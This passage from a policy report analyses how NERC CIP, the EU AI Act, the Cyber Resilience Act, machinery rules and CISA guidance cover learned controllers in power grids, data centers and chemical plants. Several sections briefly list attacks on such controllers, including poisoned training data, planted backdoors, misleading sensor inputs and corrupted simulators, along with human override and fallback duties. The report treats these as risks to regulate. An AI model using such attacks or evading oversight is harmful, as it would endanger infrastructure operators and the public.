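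It is less clear whether NERC CIP covers tools that only advise operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations. Such a tool could be covered if operators rely on it from minute to minute, because NERC's guidance counts their awareness of the grid's condition among the functions that matter. The argument for excluding it is that a person still makes the decisions.

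CIP-010-4 requires utilities to keep a baseline record of the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches on high- and medium-impact systems. They must authorize any change from the baseline and update the record within 30 days. NERC has written newer versions of the standard to accommodate virtual machines.

Retraining fits badly into this scheme. It changes the weights but not the operating system, the program or the ports, so a utility could argue that the baseline has not changed. An auditor might answer that the weights are custom software. Then a controller that retrains daily would need an authorization every day, and could go through 30 versions before the deadline for recording the first. The sensible course is to list the model's version and checksum in the baseline and approve a retraining plan in advance.

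CIP-013, which covers the supply chain, requires the utility to have a plan for buying equipment and software. For example, the plan must provide for vendors to report security incidents and known flaws, and for staff to verify that software is genuine. The standard has no requirements for how a vendor trains a model. The training computer probably also fails the 15-minute test, because it affects the grid only when someone installs its next model.

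Most of the learned controllers now in service fall well outside the NERC CIP rules. Offices and data centers are customers of the grid, and home car chargers are all on local distribution lines, which federal law excludes from NERC's authority. NERC's proposed standards for large computing loads would bring some data centers under its authority, but that alone wouldn't make a cooling controller a grid asset under CIP-002.

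### Whether the EU AI Act covers an optimizer

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. One Annex III entry, set out in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, covers AI used as "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure", in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An efficiency optimizer is therefore high-risk only if it counts as a safety component.

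The EU changed the AI Act's definition of "safety component" in 2026 through a law known as the digital omnibus. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text, in force since July 27. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimization and efficiency, but the next paragraph still covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

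According to a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider, usually the vendor, decides what a system is for. But a vendor can't avoid the law by calling a dangerous controller an optimizer, because the last paragraph depends on what happens when the system fails. That paragraph mentions health and safety but not property, so an optimizer that could destroy an expensive compressor in an empty room may stay outside the high-risk class.

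The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) treat optimizers more leniently. They date from May, before the new definition took effect. Their main test is whether the AI directly protects the infrastructure from physical damage, and systems that only improve efficiency or cost are excluded. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, which is the opposite of NERC's approach. The draft covers only operators that a national government has designated as critical under a separate EU directive.

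The draft's examples don't settle whether a controller that acts on its own is covered. They exclude a system that forecasts electricity demand, because other equipment handles safety, and software that analyzes traffic without changing any signals. They include AI that adjusts traffic lights because a malfunction could cause crashes, even though a main benefit is better traffic flow. A closed-loop dispatch controller resembles the traffic-light system more than the demand forecaster.

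Applied to the kinds of controller discussed so far, the new definition and the draft would probably give these results:

| Learned controller | Listed sector? | Probable classification under Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling optimizer in an office building | No | Not high-risk |
| Cooling optimizer in a designated data center with independent cut-outs | Yes | Not high-risk |
| Fire-alarm controller in a designated cloud data center | Yes | High-risk |
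| Closed-loop dispatch by a designated grid operator | Yes | High-risk if its failure could endanger people despite the grid's protection |
| Distillation controller in a synthetic-rubber plant | No | Not high-risk |
| Acid-gas controller in a designated gas-treatment plant | Yes | Depends on what its failure could release and on the shutdown system |

The AI Act could treat EU plants like those in the last two rows differently, although both handle dangerous materials. A plant like ENEOS's would fall outside Annex III, which doesn't list chemicals, while one like Fadhili could fall inside because the draft treats natural-gas processing as part of the gas supply.

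A backup is also a poor reason to ignore an optimizer that runs a process closer to its limits, because the plant will depend on the backup more often. The draft addresses whether a backup exists, but not how much more often the optimizer will cause it to be needed.

### What a high-risk controller has to do

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system should tolerate errors and faults, if necessary with a backup or fail-safe plan. A system that keeps learning must limit the risk that its own outputs distort its later training.

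The EU AI Act's cybersecurity paragraph addresses attacks on learned controllers more directly than anything in IEC 62443 or NERC CIP. Where appropriate, the provider must guard against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs chosen to cause mistakes, and theft of confidential information. This covers observation perturbations and most ways of planting a backdoor. Lowering a cost weight in a predictive controller falls under a more general duty to resist outsiders' attempts to alter a system's performance.

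Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how large a false reading a controller should withstand or how much performance it may lose. Measures like those of Tjhay and colleagues could quantify both, but someone has to choose the limits for each plant.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override the system or stop it safely. It doesn't require a person to approve each command, which would mean 288 approvals a day on a five-minute cycle. A tested fallback with a single off switch would meet much of the requirement.

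Under the Act, retraining doesn't require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented the changes at the first assessment, because such changes don't count as a substantial modification. A model change protocol fits this rule well. For infrastructure systems in Annex III, providers do the assessment themselves, without an outside body. An operator that builds a controller for its own use has the same duties as a vendor.

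The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of hardware and software to design their products securely, handle vulnerabilities and supply updates. Its reporting duties began in September 2026, and the rest apply from December 11, 2027. Under the omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the act's security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the requirements concern general product security, so protection against poisoning and misleading inputs depends largely on how seriously the maker treats them in its risk assessment.

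The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and could cover a packaged chiller or compressor. It covers learned components that perform safety functions and requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious interference. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add further health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. An optimizer that only chooses a chiller's setpoint usually won't be a safety component under the Machinery Regulation either, but an operator who adds one to an existing machine should check whether it creates a hazard the manufacturer didn't foresee.

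Controllers outside all of these product rules may still come under NIS2, an EU directive that requires larger energy companies, data-center providers and chemical manufacturers to manage their cybersecurity risks. The directive covers the company's networks and procedures but has no specific requirements for how a controller is trained.

### Later dates and missing standards

The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for the systems listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

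A high-risk system already in use before December 2, 2027, stays outside the EU AI Act unless its design changes significantly, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. Daily retraining with the same network and limits would probably not count as a significant design change, so a dispatch controller that a private company installs in November 2027 could be retrained on new data for years without coming under the high-risk rules.

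The delay is mainly due to late technical standards. Once the EU publishes a harmonized standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the part of the law it covers. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described these standards as still to come. Until they are published, each provider has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of robustness means for a chiller or a power grid.

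The classification guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so even the final version won't settle disputes. An operator planning a closed-loop dispatch controller would be unwise to rely on the May draft's sentence about optimizers.

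### Guidance from CISA and its partners

The December 2025 principles from CISA and eight partner agencies have no legal force, and their disclaimer says that following them is voluntary. But they deal directly with AI in operational technology, and they cover the buildings, distribution grids and chemical plants that the laws above leave out.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They think large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions for such equipment. Most of their examples involve AI that predicts maintenance needs, detects anomalies or makes recommendations.

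The advice is better read as allowing a controller to act without a person approving each command. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to decide when a person steps in. The chilled-water controller could then run by itself within 6 to 10 °C and call an operator if a second sensor disagreed. A strict reading would rule out most of the controllers in this field, including Google's cooling system and the ENEOS column, because they run without such approval.

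CISA and its partners also want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI's output falls below performance or safety limits, but they leave the numbers to the operator. For the data hall with a 32 °C limit, one such threshold would be 29.6 °C, the temperature at which its baseline controller has to take over. Other recommendations, useful after an incident, are to keep an inventory of AI components and the equipment that depends on them, record each system's inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its commands from an operator's.

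The agencies also say that current international AI standards mostly fit office and business computing. IEC 62443 was written for industrial equipment but doesn't appear to mention trained models, so an operator has to combine it with the AI standards. The few AI security standards the agencies list come from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body.

### Are the rules too loose or too heavy?

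Critics who find the rules too loose can cite nearly every exemption above. Vendors define their product's purpose and assess it themselves, older systems can stay outside the rules, and a controller's legal status may depend on whether a government has designated its owner. According to the law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, the Commission resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk class more broadly.

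Regulators arguably don't need to certify every optimizer if a dependable safeguard sits between it and the equipment. I think this is right for a cooling controller that a protected PLC confines to safe setpoints. The argument is less convincing for a controller that moves a dangerous process closer to its trip limits, or one that a vendor installs at hundreds of sites that are each too small to trigger legal requirements.

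Industry has mostly made the opposite complaint. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The EU partly conceded the point in the omnibus's recitals, which say that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

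The delay addresses much of that complaint, and the exclusion of pure optimizers addresses more of it, but a strange incentive remains. A learned detector that can only add shutdowns is a safety component because of its purpose, so in a designated plant it would probably face the full set of duties, while the optimizer that makes those shutdowns necessary may face none. A company could reasonably decide to buy the optimizer and skip the detector. Lighter duties for a detector that can't block a conventional trip would reduce this problem, provided its false alarms can't themselves cause a hazard.

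Strict change-control rules can also delay security patches. Approving a change plan in advance is better than exempting the model from those rules, because a poisoned update looks just like a routine one.

### Coverage and gaps

The table describes what each regime asks for where it applies.

| Regime | Network | Software | Model | Data | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Zones and conduits | Secure development and updates | As an ordinary file | Integrity and secrecy | Separates safety equipment |
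| NERC CIP | Protected perimeters | Baselines and change records | Unclear | Sensitive system information | Grid reliability only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Through general cybersecurity | Yes | Poisoning and misleading inputs | Quality and poisoning of training data | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The product's own connections | Secure design and updates | Through the maker's risk assessment | Data the product handles | Indirectly |
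| Machinery Regulation | Protection against interference | Safety-related control software | Learned safety components | Safety-related data | Yes, for machines |
| CISA and partners (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Drift, testing and monitoring | Yes | Yes |

None of the three appears to address the risk of an attacker corrupting the simulator, though the AI Act's rules on training data probably apply to the data a simulator produces. They protect the weights and limits inside a predictive controller as configuration files, but have few other requirements for them. They also mostly don't cover equipment wear from too many starts, since it damages property slowly and rarely endangers anyone.

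An operator can address these omissions in the purchase contract. It can require the vendor to hand over a record of the simulator and training data, report every model change, accept limits on motor starts, and deliver a controller that runs without a permanent internet connection. A contract can't cover a fleet of home chargers or batteries this way, because no single operator buys them all. None of these regimes has a rule that counts small devices together.
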